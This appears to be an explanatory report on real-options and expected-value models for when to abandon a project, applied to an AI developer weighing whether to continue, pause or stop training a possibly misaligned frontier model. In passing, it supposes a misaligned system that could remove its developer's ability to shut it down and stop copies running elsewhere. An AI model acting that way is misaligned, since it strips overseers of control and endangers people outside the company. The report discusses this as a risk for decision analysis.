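# When should a company abandon a risky project? Real-options and expected-value models, applied to AI developers

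## What does it mean to treat stopping a project as an option?

Real-options analysis is a branch of finance that values the choices a company keeps open before and during a project. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to start, delay, suspend, expand or abandon a project later. It is called "real" because it applies to something like an oil field, a drug patent or a research programme, whereas traders buy and sell options on shares. In this analysis, the right to stop may be the only thing that makes a project worth starting, but a manager who thinks of stopping as plain failure will give that right no value when planning.

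This report considers the training of a frontier AI model, meaning a model at or near the limit of what any developer can build. Suppose a company partway through training finds signs of *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It can neither confirm the signs nor explain them away, and it must decide whether to continue, pause or abandon the project. Finance has no ready answer to that question, but it has a well-developed theory of an easier one, which is what to do about a project that may lose money.

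### What net present value leaves out

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 3. *Net present value*, or NPV, applies the same idea to a project that runs over several years: expected future receipts minus expected future costs, discounted to today. Discounting reflects the fact that money in hand can earn a return in the meantime, so that at a rate of 10 percent a receipt of 110 next year counts as 100 now. Çetinkaya and Thiele (2014), in *Real Options*, a survey of the field, write the formula as

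NPV = Σ E[Cₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0 to T,

where E[Cₜ] is the expected net cash flow in year t and r is the discount rate. The rule that goes with it tells the manager to proceed if the NPV is zero or more and to stop if it is negative.

The formula counts only future money. A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no present choice can recover. The standard model leaves it out, though there are arguments about whether it always should. An *avoidable cost* is future spending that stopping would save. Contracts can make the two hard to tell apart. If a company has signed for three more years of electricity, it can avoid that bill only to the extent that it can end the contract or resell the power.

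Critics of NPV usually object to its assumptions about managers. In his primer *Real Options*, Trigeorgis calls the traditional version "passive" because it is calculated as if the company commits at the outset to one plan and follows it to the end of the project's life, whatever happens. Real managers revise their plans, so he would keep the passive NPV as an input and add the value of the options that come from active management.

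Three of those options are ways of stopping. A company can delay starting a project, pause it, which it can undo at a cost, or abandon it, which is either irreversible or much more expensive to undo. A company that abandons a project keeps whatever a buyer will pay for the assets and whatever spending it saves.

### A project in two stages

An example with invented numbers shows where the value of the option to stop comes from. Stage one of a project costs 100. Stage two yields 300 with probability 0.4 or loses 150 with probability 0.6. The company learns which outcome it faces after paying for stage one but before starting stage two. The example leaves out discounting.

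A company that has bound itself to finish expects

−100 + (0.4 × 300) + (0.6 × −150) = −70.

A company that is free to stop after stage one will go on when the news is good and quit when it is bad, so it expects

−100 + (0.4 × 300) + (0.6 × 0) = +20.

The right to stop is therefore worth 90, because it has a 0.6 chance of avoiding a loss of 150. The two companies face the same technology and the same market. More often than not, the free company will spend 100 and have nothing to show for it, but that outcome does not show that starting was a mistake.

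The option to stop is worth 90 only if there is uncertainty, information that arrives in time, and the freedom to act on it. If stage two were certain to yield its average of 30, the company would always finish, and the right to stop would be worth nothing because the company would never use it. In *The Promise and Peril of Real Options*, Damodaran makes the general point that a project has no option value if its cash flows are certain and will not change.

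Now suppose the uncertainty returns, but the company can resolve it only after stage two is over. At the end of stage one, the company has spent 100, and stage two has an expected value of +30. It is free to stop but has no reason to, so it continues, and the expected value of the whole project is still −70. A test that is right only some of the time falls between these cases and adds between 0 and 90 to the project's expected value.

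A company isn't always free to abandon a project. A loan covenant or a customer's contract can prevent it, and so can a plant that nobody else wants. Çetinkaya and Thiele reproduce a survey by Busby and Pitts, who asked finance officers how often different kinds of flexibility occurred in their capital projects. Forty-nine percent said the option to abandon occurred in a fifth of projects or fewer, and 5 percent said it occurred in more than four-fifths. For the option to postpone, 30 percent said more than four-fifths. This suggests that companies find it much easier to postpone a project than to abandon it once it has started.

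### Delay as a call, abandonment as a put

A *call option* on a share is the right to buy it at a fixed price, the exercise price, up to some date. A *put option* is the right to sell it at a fixed price. The holder of either option can let it lapse, so the most they can lose is what they paid for it.

The option to delay a project resembles a call option, because a company with exclusive rights can "buy" the finished project, worth V, by paying the investment cost I. When the rights are about to expire, they are worth V − I if that is positive and zero otherwise. Damodaran applied this to Avonex, a multiple sclerosis drug for which Biogen held a patent with 17 years left. He put the present value of the receipts from an immediate launch at $3.422 billion and the development cost at $2.875 billion, giving a net present value (NPV) of $547 million. Under the NPV rule, Biogen should launch,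 but he valued the patent, as a call, at $907 million, even after allowing for the patent-protected profits Biogen would lose by waiting. On his assumptions, the right to launch was worth more than an immediate launch, so a positive NPV was not enough reason to go ahead at once.

The option to abandon a project resembles a put option, with the project's salvage value as the exercise price. NYU Stern's *Valuing an Option to Abandon* describes a hypothetical property venture in which Disney invests $250 million for expected receipts worth $254 million today, and may sell its share back to its partner for $150 million at any time in the next five years. This right works like insurance, because Disney would use it only if its share were worth less than $150 million.

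Trigeorgis models the option to pause by treating each year of a plant's operation as a separate call option. The owner can pay that year's running costs to receive that year's revenue, or leave the plant idle. This works best when switching between running and idling costs little, an assumption worth checking.

Trigeorgis values several such rights, one at a time, on a single oil project. The project costs $104 million and is worth $100 million today. In a year it will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability.

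| Right the company holds | Project's value with that right ($ million) | Value of the right alone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.00 | – |
| Delay the start by a year | 25.07 | 29.07 |
| Switch the assets to their best alternative use | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| Stop between two instalments of the cost | −1.33 | 2.67 |

In the last row, the company pays 44 now and must pay 64.8 next year to continue. If the project's value has fallen to 60 by then, the second payment would be more than the project is worth, so the company walks away. The right to walk away adds value, but not enough to make the project worth starting. Delay does far better because the company has spent nothing when it learns the project's value. The gap between the two rows, 26.4, is the 44 paid up front times the weight of 0.6 that the calculation gives to the bad outcome.

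Trigeorgis gives the fall a weight of 0.6, although the two outcomes are equally likely, because he takes his weights from market prices. He assumes that a traded asset, such as oil, moves in step with the project. It costs 20 today and will cost either 36 or 12 in a year. With a safe interest rate of 8 percent, today's price equals the discounted average of next year's prices only if the rise has a weight of 0.4 and the fall a weight of 0.6, because 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 12 = 21.6, and 21.6 / 1.08 = 20. These "risk-neutral" weights already include the market's price for bearing risk, so he can discount everything at the safe rate.

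The method depends on such an asset existing. Damodaran warns that the resulting values should be treated with caution when the underlying asset is not traded. The main alternative is the decision tree, in which the analyst writes down each choice and each chance event, estimates the probabilities of the events, and works backwards from the end, choosing the better branch at every decision. The two-stage example above is a very small decision tree. It is hard to name a traded asset whose price follows the probability that a particular AI model is misaligned, so the tree is the more natural tool for an AI developer, although its probabilities will be a matter of judgement.

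### Where the idea came from

Analysts studied abandonment before they described it as an option. According to *Valuing Oil Properties*, they developed decision trees for projects in the 1960s from statistical decision theory. Robichek and Van Horne (1967), in *Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting*, examined how a project's resale value should affect the decision to invest in it. Their rule was to abandon a project once its abandonment value exceeds the present value of its remaining cash flows. Dyl and Long (1969), in a comment on that article, objected that the first date on which quitting is worth more than carrying on to the end may not be the best date to quit, because the company might do better by quitting later.

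In 1973 Black and Scholes, and separately Merton, published methods for pricing calls and puts on shares. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, an MIT working paper, divided a company's market value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later, and argued that the opportunities are call options whose exercise price is the future investment. He wanted to explain why companies do not borrow as much as they can, and argued that a company with risky debt will sometimes pass up a good investment because too much of the gain would go to its creditors. The abstract of the version published in 1977 contains the phrase "real options", and *Real Options Analysis*, a later review of the valuation methods, credits Myers with coining it.

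Kensinger (1980), in *Project Abandonment as a Put Option*, brought the two lines of work together. He argued that the work of the 1960s missed much of what gives an option its value because it entered abandonment value in the cash-flow forecast. In his model, a project is worth more when its assets are durable and have many other uses. It is also worth more when the intended use is riskier and has little to do with those other uses, because the owner keeps the gains and can escape part of the losses. A good exit is therefore a reason to take bigger gambles, provided the exit works.

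### The AI developer's version

The AI company's decision fits this frame. Training and testing up to now are stage one, and their cost is sunk. Further training and release are stage two. Evidence about misalignment arrives between the two. Continuing means paying the avoidable costs and going on as planned. Pausing keeps the model and the team together while the company looks for better evidence, but it leaves capacity idle and delays revenue. Abandoning saves the remaining spending and frees the computer chips for other work. Trigeorgis notes that general-purpose assets have a higher salvage value than specialised ones, so the chips should hold their value fairly well. But if the developer suspects that the half-trained model is misaligned, selling it would only pass the problem to someone else.

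The model fits AI developers less well in other ways. The news resolves the uncertainty in the two-stage example, but it does not do so for an AI developer. The most the company in the example can lose, even if it is bound to finish, is 250, whereas a misaligned system could do most of its harm to people who own no shares in its developer. Rivals may also be training similar models, and Damodaran (2012) says in his lecture slides, *Valuation*, that real options are worth most when only one company can use them and lose value as it becomes easier for competitors to enter. To use the Black-Scholes formula, Kensinger has to assume that information builds up gradually, with "no sudden shocking surprises".

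Options to stop also differ in how long they last. In the Disney example, a partner has agreed to pay $150 million if Disney stops at any time within five years, however the venture is doing. An AI developer has no such agreement. It can stop only while it can still shut the system down and prevent copies from running elsewhere, and a badly misaligned system might take that ability away.

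## How is the right moment to abandon calculated?

The company in the two-stage example could quit on only one date. Most companies can quit on any day, and their prospects keep changing, so they need a rule they can apply at any time. In the standard models, that rule is a *stopping threshold*, a level of revenue below which stopping is better than continuing. The threshold is usually well below the level at which the project starts to lose money.

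### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a project brings in revenue of x a year and costs c a year to run. Revenue follows a random walk, moving up or down by a small random percentage each day. Its average yearly growth rate, the *drift*, is a, and the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change, the *volatility*, is s. The company cares only about expected value and discounts at a rate r, which has to be higher than a or the project would be infinitely valuable. The company can quit for good at any time by paying an exit cost E, which is negative if the assets would sell for more than closure costs.

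A company that had to run the project for ever would value it at

x / (r − a) − c / r,

which is the present value of the revenue minus that of the running costs. The right to quit adds to this. That right pays nothing until the company uses it, so until then its value has to grow at the rate r on average to be worth holding. A quantity of the form xᵇ grows on average at ab + ½s²b(b − 1) a year, so b has to solve

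½s²b(b − 1) + ab − r = 0.

This equation has one positive and one negative solution. The right to quit loses value as revenue rises, because the company becomes less likely to use it, so b must be the negative one. The whole project is then worth

V(x) = x / (r − a) − c / r + Axᵇ.

That leaves two unknowns, the number A and the threshold x*, and it takes two conditions to find them.

*Value-matching* requires V(x*) = −E, which means that when the company quits, the project is worth exactly what quitting yields. This holds for any threshold the company might choose, including a bad one.

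The *smooth-pasting* condition identifies the best threshold. It requires V(x) to have the same slope at x* as the value of stopping, which is constant at −E, so the slope of V must be zero there. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, explains that if the slopes differed, creating a kink, x* would not be the best place to quit. The company would do better on average by waiting for the next small move in revenue, then continuing if it was up and quitting if it was down.

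The smooth-pasting condition gives Ax*ᵇ = −x* / (b(r − a)). Putting this into the value-matching condition and rearranging gives

x* = (r − a) × (c/r − E) × b/(b − 1).

Smith and McCardle use the same formula in *Valuing Oil Properties*, adjusted for royalties and taxes. If E is larger than c/r, the company should never quit, because leaving would cost more than paying the running costs for ever.

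### Why a company should put up with losses

In an invented example, a project's revenue has no drift, the discount rate is 5 percent, running costs are 100 a year and there is no exit cost. At a volatility of 20 percent, b is −1.158 and b/(b − 1) is 0.537, so the company should stay until revenue falls to about 54. At a volatility of 40 percent, b is −0.435 and the threshold is about 30. The company should therefore accept losses of up to about 46 a year at the lower volatility and 70 at the higher.

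Continuing a project that is expected to lose money can be worthwhile, because quitting gives up the chance of a recovery. At a revenue of 54 and a volatility of 20 percent, committing to run the project forever is worth −927 and the right to quit later is worth +927, so the two cancel out. Above 54, the right to quit is worth more than the expected losses.

Volatility matters because it changes how soon a recovery might come. With no drift, the chance that revenue ever climbs from 54 back to 100 is 54 percent at any volatility, but recoveries come four times as fast, on average, when volatility is 40 percent as when it is 20 percent. An earlier recovery is worth more today. Falls also come faster, but the company can escape those by quitting. This reasoning assumes that the company can lose no more than the running costs by staying, which would not be true of a project that could end in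 catastrophe.

The next table shows what the same project is worth under different rules for quitting, with a volatility of 20 percent and a current revenue of 100.

| Revenue at which the company quits | Value of the project today |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 75 | 358 |
| 54 | 451 |
| 40 | 415 |
| 30 | 347 |
| Never | 0 |

Quitting at the first sign of a loss wastes as much as never quitting. Between those extremes, the company can misjudge the timing to some extent, since quitting at 40 instead of the correct 54 costs only 36.

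The threshold also depends on expected revenue growth and exit costs. If the company expects revenue to shrink by 5 percent a year, the threshold rises from 54 to 76, because recovery is less likely. An exit cost of 500 lowers the threshold from 54 to 40, while being able to sell the assets for 500 raises it from 54 to 67. An AI developer that can easily resell its chips should therefore quit sooner than one that can't.

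Smith and McCardle apply the formula to a real oil field in west Texas with 35 wells. The owner should abandon it when revenue falls below $259,699 a year, which leaves $192,677 after royalties and taxes to cover running costs of $255,500. A "myopic" owner, who quits as soon as the field starts losing money, would leave at $346,742. The field's value under the two rules never differs by more than $52,000, about a fifth of one year's running costs, whereas quitting at break-even in the invented example loses four and a half years' running costs.

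Output from the Texas field falls by about 10 percent a year, so the owner has little to gain from waiting for a recovery. If newer models take a frontier AI model's customers just as steadily, its developer has less reason to wait than the invented example suggests. Smith and McCardle also consider an owner who fixes the closing date in advance. Committing to the best such date, about 14 years away, would leave the owner $528,000 worse off than following the best threshold. For this owner, ignoring new information was much more expensive than reacting to it too soon.

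### The range in which nothing changes

The decision to start a project has a similar threshold. McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied a company that can make a single irreversible investment at any time, and Weeds derives their result as a special case of her model. The company should wait until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is the positive solution of the equation for b. With no drift, a discount rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the project must be worth 1.86 times its cost. Under the NPV rule, it only has to be worth its cost.

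Dixit (1989) combines the decisions to start and to stop in one model. An idle company can pay an entry cost to start, and a running company can stop but must pay the entry cost again to restart. Weeds gives an example with the same drift, volatility and discount rate as the invented project above. If running costs are 100 a year and starting costs 50, an idle company should start when revenue reaches 131, and a running company should stop when revenue falls to 80.

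When revenue is between 80 and 131, neither company should change what it is doing. At 100, for example, a company that is already running should carry on and an idle one should stay out, even though they face the same market. Economists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that the right action depends on the company's history as well as on present conditions. An observer therefore cannot tell from years of losses alone whether a company is being patient or refusing to admit a mistake, a difficulty that archival studies of these thresholds have to overcome.

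The exit threshold is 80 in this example, compared with 54 in the earlier one, only because the company can restart. A company that can restart for half a year's running costs gives up little by stopping, so it should stop sooner. If restarting were free, it would stop whenever revenue fell below 100 and restart whenever revenue rose above 100. McDonald and Siegel (1985) valued a plant that its owner can shut down and reopen at no cost. A developer that can pause cheaply should therefore pause on weaker evidence than it would need to abandon the model.

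In Dixit's model, an idle company pays nothing while it waits. In practice, a suspended project needs upkeep. A mine needs pumping, and an AI developer has to keep its research team. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) therefore treats suspension as a separate state between running and abandonment. Smith and McCardle outline the same extension for an oil field. The owner may have to pay once to suspend production and again to resume it, and some fixed costs continue in between. The owner then needs one threshold for suspending production, another for resuming it, and a third for abandoning the field while production is suspended. If upkeep is expensive enough, the owner should abandon the field without suspending production first.

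Weeds also found a case where a company should stop while it still expects a profit. She considers a research project that could succeed at any time and would earn a patent whose value rises and falls. In her main example, success takes two years on average. She scales the patent's value so that research breaks even at 1.00, and finds that the company should abandon the research once the value falls to 1.06. In Dixit's model, with the same costs, the company should abandon it at 0.80.

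Weeds explains that a company can make a discovery only once. If it succeeds while the patent is worth little, it has to sell at the low price. Stopping lets it make the discovery later, when the patent may be worth more. This result requires a low restart cost and a good chance of early success. It also depends on Weeds's assumption that the company has no rivals who could make the discovery first. A frontier AI developer does have rivals, so it cannot count on the discovery still being available when it resumes work.

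### Valuing the right to quit as a put

A company that knows what it would get for quitting and how long the offer lasts can value the right to quit without calculating a threshold. For the Disney venture, with its five-year right to sell for $150 million, NYU Stern assumes 30 percent volatility, a 7 percent safe interest rate, and a 4 percent annual loss in the share's value as the 25-year project runs down.

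With these inputs, the Black-Scholes formula gives a risk-neutral probability of 0.25 that the share will be worth less than $150 million after five years. The $150 million is worth $105.7 million today, and multiplying that by the probability gives $26.5 million. Disney would give up its share in those cases, and the present value of what it would give up is $18.6 million. The difference, $7.86 million, is the value of the right to sell. Adding it to the venture's NPV of $4 million gives a total of $11.86 million. The formula assumes that Disney can sell only at the end of the five years, so the right to sell at any time is worth at least $7.86 million. At a volatility of 40 percent, the formula gives about $16 million for the right to sell.

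Few companies have a buyer who has promised a price. Damodaran points out that the salvage value is usually an estimate, may change during the project, and may even be negative if the company has to pay severance. *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory* (Myers and Majd, 1983) treats abandonment as a put whose exercise price can change over time. This approach would suit AI chips, whose resale price falls as better ones appear.

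### What if no traded asset behaves like the project?

The Black-Scholes formula assumes that an investor could copy an option's payoffs by trading the underlying asset and borrowing or lending. The option must therefore cost the same as the copy. To copy an option on a project, the investor would need a traded "twin" of the project, like the oil in Trigeorgis's example, and an unfinished AI model has none. Shares in a rival developer would be a poor substitute, since they might rise on the news that the company's model had failed.

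Borison's *Real Options Analysis* raises this objection for corporate projects in general. He sees little reason to expect the value of any one factory or research project to move closely with the price of a particular share, and he found that authors who relied on a twin offered no evidence that one usually exists. Even Dixit and Pindyck, whom he quotes, accept that a research venture with unpredictable results may have no twin. In that case they recommend working backwards using the company's own probabilities and discount rate.

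Some writers, including Copeland and Antikarov, reply that the project can be its own twin. They use its NPV without any options to estimate what it would sell for, and apply option pricing to that estimate. They argue that anyone who uses NPV has already assumed that a comparable traded asset exists. But as Borison notes, NPV only needs an asset with a similar exposure to the market as a whole, which is enough to set a discount rate, whereas option pricing needs one that gives the same return as the project in every possible outcome.

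Borison applies five methods to the same gas field to show how much the choice of method can matter. The company can buy and develop the field now for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. It does not know how much gas the field holds or what gas will sell for.

| Method | Net gain from buying now ($ million) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Option pricing, with a listed gas company as the twin | −18 | Neither |
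| Option pricing, with the analyst's own estimates | 50 | Buy the option |
| Option pricing, with the project as its own twin | 147 | Buy the field now |
| Decision tree, with judged probabilities throughout | 299 | Buy the field now |
| Market prices for the gas price, judgement for the quantity | 50 | Buy the option |

The comparison overstates how much the methods differ, because Borison also changes the inputs. He assumes 100 billion cubic feet of gas when he uses the listed company as a twin, but an average of 145 billion in the two rows that favour buying immediately. Even so, a company free to choose its method could justify any of the three decisions.

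Borison prefers the method in the last row, which Smith and Nau developed in 1995 and Smith and McCardle applied to the Texas oil field. It separates *market risks*, which the company can hedge by trading, from *private risks*, which it cannot. The price of oil is a market risk, and the output of a particular field is a private risk. For each possible market outcome, the analyst averages over the private risks using judged probabilities. The analyst then averages these values across the market outcomes using risk-neutral weights, and discounts the result at the safe rate.

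Here is an invented example for an AI developer. In a year it will have a finished model, and releasing it would bring in 200, less a power bill of either 60 or 240. The company judges that there is a 0.7 chance that its tests will clear the model, and it will not release the model otherwise. It can buy the power in advance for 132, which implies weights of 0.6 on the low bill and 0.4 on the high one, because 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 240 = 132. If the bill is low and the model passes, the company earns 140. If the bill is high, it cancels the release, because going ahead would lose 40. With a safe rate of 5 percent, the project is worth

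0.6 × 0.7 × 140 / 1.05 = 56.

The company does not need its own forecast of power prices. If its analysts think the market price is wrong, they can trade power contracts without changing the plan for the model. But the company cannot get the 0.7 from any market. If the right figure is 0.5, the project is worth 40.

This answers the objection about the missing twin, and the threshold formula still applies. Smith and McCardle take the drift of the oil price from futures prices, but a company with an AI project would have to use its own estimates. They also find that allowing for an owner who dislikes risk moves the Texas threshold by only $338 a year.

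It is harder to carry over their assumption that what a company privately knows about its project does not help it predict future market prices. This assumption is safe for a single oil field but much less safe for a leading AI developer, because evidence that its best model is misaligned could, once public, move the price of chips and of its rivals' shares.

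## Does the advice to wait survive a risk of catastrophe?

In the models so far, a company should accept some losses because it can't undo quitting, and it should accept larger losses when its future is less certain. That advice assumes the company can correct course later, which an AI developer can't count on. If it abandons a sound model, it may never get its team and customers back, but if it keeps training a misaligned one, it may cause irreparable harm. Uncertainty is a reason to delay irreversible acts, but here quitting and continuing may both be irreversible.

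Climate policy has the same problem. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two irreversibilities: governments cannot recover what they spend on controlling emissions, and they may not be able to reverse the warming. Waiting for better science protects the money, but the damage grows in the meantime. "Wait" can therefore mean opposite things. For a company running a loss-making plant, it means carrying on, but for an AI developer it may mean pausing, because carrying on may be dangerous.

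### Why volatility stops helping

In the two-stage project described earlier, stage two yielded 300 with probability 0.4 or lost 150 with probability 0.6, and a company free to stop expected +20. Suppose the outcomes spread out to a gain of 450 and a loss of 250. Stage two still has an average of +30, but the free company now expects

−100 + (0.4 × 450) + (0.6 × 0) = +80.

A company that is free to stop keeps the larger gain and avoids the larger loss. A company that has committed to finishing still expects −70, so the wider spread of outcomes is worth nothing to it. A catastrophe without warning puts the free company in the same position, because the loss arrives before the company knows it should stop.

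The exit threshold shows the effect too. The invented project from the previous section had running costs of 100 a year, a discount rate of 5 percent and no drift or exit cost. Now add a *hazard rate* h, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe ends the project and costs the company a further L, and quitting removes the danger. Each year of operation then carries an expected catastrophe cost of hL on top of the running costs c. The company also discounts at r + h, because the project may not survive to earn its future revenue. The threshold becomes

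x* = (c + hL) × b/(b − 1),

where b solves the same equation as before with r + h in place of r.

| Catastrophe | Threshold at 20 percent volatility | Threshold at 40 percent volatility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 30 |
| 2 percent a year, ends the project | 59 | 36 |
| 2 percent a year, ends the project and costs a further 5,000 | 118 | 72 |

A catastrophe that only ends the project hardly changes the decision. If it also costs 5,000, the company should quit, at the lower volatility, while it is still making a profit of 18 a year. More volatile revenue still makes waiting more worthwhile in every row, because the company can escape a fall in revenue by quitting. It has no such escape from the hazard, so a higher hazard always raises the threshold in this example.

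### The value of finding out first

Environmental economists also studied this problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) considered development that cannot be reversed, such as clearing a forest. A preserved forest can still be cleared later, so if information about its worth will arrive in the meantime, preserving it has an additional value, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*.

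Fisher (1997) restates the idea for two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting if the decision-maker will learn the truth before choosing again, minus the expected value of waiting if they will not. It is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about expected value should count it too.

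Here is an invented example for an AI developer. Continuing gains 10 but carries a 20 percent chance of a loss of 40, so the company expects

10 − (0.2 × 40) = +2.

On the NPV rule, it should continue. But suppose it can wait, at a cost of 3, and find out whether the loss would happen. It will then go ahead with probability 0.8 and stop with probability 0.2, so it expects

(0.8 × 10) − 3 = +5.

The company should wait, even though continuing has a positive expected value. If it learned nothing by waiting, it would still go ahead afterwards, with an expected value of 2 − 3 = −1. The quasi-option value is therefore 5 − (−1) = 6, which the company can compare directly with the cost of the delay.

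Sources define quasi-option value differently, which affects the numbers. Fisher argues that it is formally the same as the option to postpone an investment in Dixit and Pindyck's textbook, but the two differ in this example. The right to postpone raises the company's expected value from 2 to 5, so it is worth 3. It would be worth 6 only if waiting were free. The OECD chapter cites a proof by Traeger (2014) that the two concepts are distinct, although the chapter's own formula for quasi-option value also gives 3.

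All this depends on learning something during the delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some evidence about AI models does arrive this way, since a developer can keep testing its current model while it trains nothing new. But it may have to build a stronger model to learn how one behaves. If it needs that evidence, pausing has no quasi-option value, and the company in the example would do better to continue, with an expected value of +2, than to wait, with an expected value of −1.

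There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than the basic question of what the forest was worth. For an AI developer, the corresponding question is how large the loss would be. If the loss in the example should be 400 instead of 40, continuing has an expected value of −70, and the company can rule it out without option theory.

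### The bad-news principle

In the example, the company waits only because it might learn something bad. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that he published as an article in 1983, turns this into a general rule. He wanted to explain why investment swings so widely over the business cycle. An investor who cannot reverse a project, but can put it off, should commit to it only if

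cost of delay > probability that commitment proves a mistake × average size of the mistake.

For the AI developer, the mistake would cost 30, which is the loss of 40 less the gain of 10. Its probability is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 6. Delay costs only 3, so the company should wait.

The rule does not depend on the value of the good outcome. Suppose success would bring 100 instead of 10, with the bad outcome still at −30. Continuing now has an expected value of 74 and waiting has one of 77, so waiting is still better by 3. Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi, in *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle*, call this Bernanke's *bad news principle*. It bears on the argument that AI's benefits are too great to delay, because a larger prize is a reason to hurry only if the loss from delay grows with it. If waiting lost 5 percent of the prize instead of a fixed 3, the company should wait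 if the prize is below 120 and go ahead if it is larger.

Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if nobody expects to reduce it soon. He compares an investor's evidence to an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles represents the investor's confidence in the project and each new observation adds one marble. The more marbles the urn already holds, the less the next one can change the mix. A developer with little evidence about its model's safety therefore has more to gain from the next observation than one that has studied its model for years.

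A company that quits for good would regret it if the market then improved. Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi give an exact rule that accounts for this. The company should value the project as if revenue at each future date equaled the highest level reached between today and that date. It should quit only if the project, even when valued this way, is worth less than quitting. In the invented project without a hazard, when revenue is 54 and volatility is 20 percent, these highs are worth as much as a steady revenue of 54 × 1.86, or about 100. That just covers the running costs, so the rule gives the same threshold as the smooth-pasting method.

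An AI developer might regret either continuing or abandoning, so it should apply Bernanke's rule to both. Either choice, made at once, saves the 3 that a pause would cost. But continuing at once carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 from catastrophe, and abandoning at once carries an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 from giving up a gain. Pausing is better than either because it costs less than both expected losses. The advice to wait therefore survives the risk of catastrophe if waiting means pausing and the pause is informative. If the test run during the pause is sometimes wrong, pausing avoids less than the full 6 or 8.

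### When progress itself is the danger

Sometimes a company has nothing to learn by pausing but must still decide how far to go. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that know how the hazard rises as their technology advances. The paper is mainly about competition between two firms, but it also derives where a firm should stop if its rival never gets started.

Let π(t) be the firm's yearly profit at technology level t, and λ(t) the hazard of advancing from that level. A catastrophe reduces profit to zero for ever. If the firm stops, the danger ends and it keeps earning from the technology it has, so its future profits are worth π/r. Advancing by a small step dt changes this value in two ways:

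- Higher profits add π′ dt / r, where π′ is the rate at which profit rises with technology.
- The chance of catastrophe takes away λπ dt / r on average.

The profit earned during the step exactly offsets the cost of waiting for later profits. The firm should therefore continue as long as

π′(t) / π(t) > λ(t).

The company should take the next step if the proportional growth in profit exceeds the hazard of that step. A step that raises profit by 5 percent is worth taking if its chance of ending everything is below about 4.8 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that profit growth exceeds the hazard up to some point and stays below it afterward, for example because profit growth slows while the hazard rises, so there is a single best place to stop.

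The discount rate does not appear in the rule because it affects the value of the gain and the value of what is at risk equally. A patient firm should therefore run the same risks as an impatient one.

Those risks can be large. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with rivalry removed, profit grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The firm should stop after about one unit. By then, its profit has risen 36 percent, but it has run a 22 percent chance of losing everything. The figures are hypothetical, but they show how much danger the rule allows a firm that counts only its own expected profit.

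### Why stopping may not end the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. In effect, disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level, so a firm that reaches a level safely can stay there safely.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of hazard, a distinction Gan credits to Bostrom (2014). *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. *State hazard* is the danger posed by a model of a given capability while it exists or is in use. It builds up over time because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The hazard in *Racing to Ruin* is entirely step hazard.

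The same decision can affect the two very differently:

| What the company does | Step hazard | State hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Develops more slowly | Same total for the same progress | More months of exposure |
| Pauses training but keeps the model in use | None during the pause | Continues |
| Stops training and withdraws the model | None | Ends if the company can shut down every copy |

Suppose a company stops training but keeps using a model with a state hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year the hazard adds up to 0.12, which Gan converts into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. After five years at the same rate, the probability would be about 45 percent. If most of the danger is of this kind, a pause in training does little good unless the company uses the time to make the existing model safer or withdraws it.

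State hazard also changes the rule for going further. If a model carries a state hazard of m a year for as long as the firm uses it, its future profits are worth π/(r + m) instead of π/r. A stronger model may bring in more profit but also have a higher m. The firm should then continue as long as

π′/π − m′/(r + m) > λ,

where m′ is the rate at which state hazard rises with technology.

In a hypothetical case, the next step raises profit by 5 percent and state hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent a year, with no step hazard. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the step lowers the company's value by about 3 percent, so the company should not take it. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the same step raises the company's value by nearly 3 percent. A patient company should therefore be more careful about state hazard than an impatient one, because it gives more weight to the future years in which the stronger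 model might fail.

### A real-options model of general AI

Gries and Naudé (2022) apply real options directly to AI in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*. They model a company trying to build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which they equate with a potential super-intelligence. The company spends a constant amount on research and can launch what it has at any time. Until then, the profit it could earn by launching changes only in sudden jumps. Breakthroughs raise this profit, and backlashes, such as a public reaction against AI or new regulation, reduce it. Profit continues to jump after the launch. The company cares only about expected value and has an unlimited life.

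These assumptions lead to a threshold like McDonald and Siegel's, with jumps in place of the small daily movements of a random walk. The company should launch once the available profit reaches

Y* = β/(β − 1) × k × I(T),

where I(T) is everything it has spent on research up to date T, with interest, and k is the discount rate less the expected growth of profit after launch. The factor β/(β − 1), which is greater than one, is the premium for giving up the option to wait. It depends on the frequency and size of the jumps before launch.

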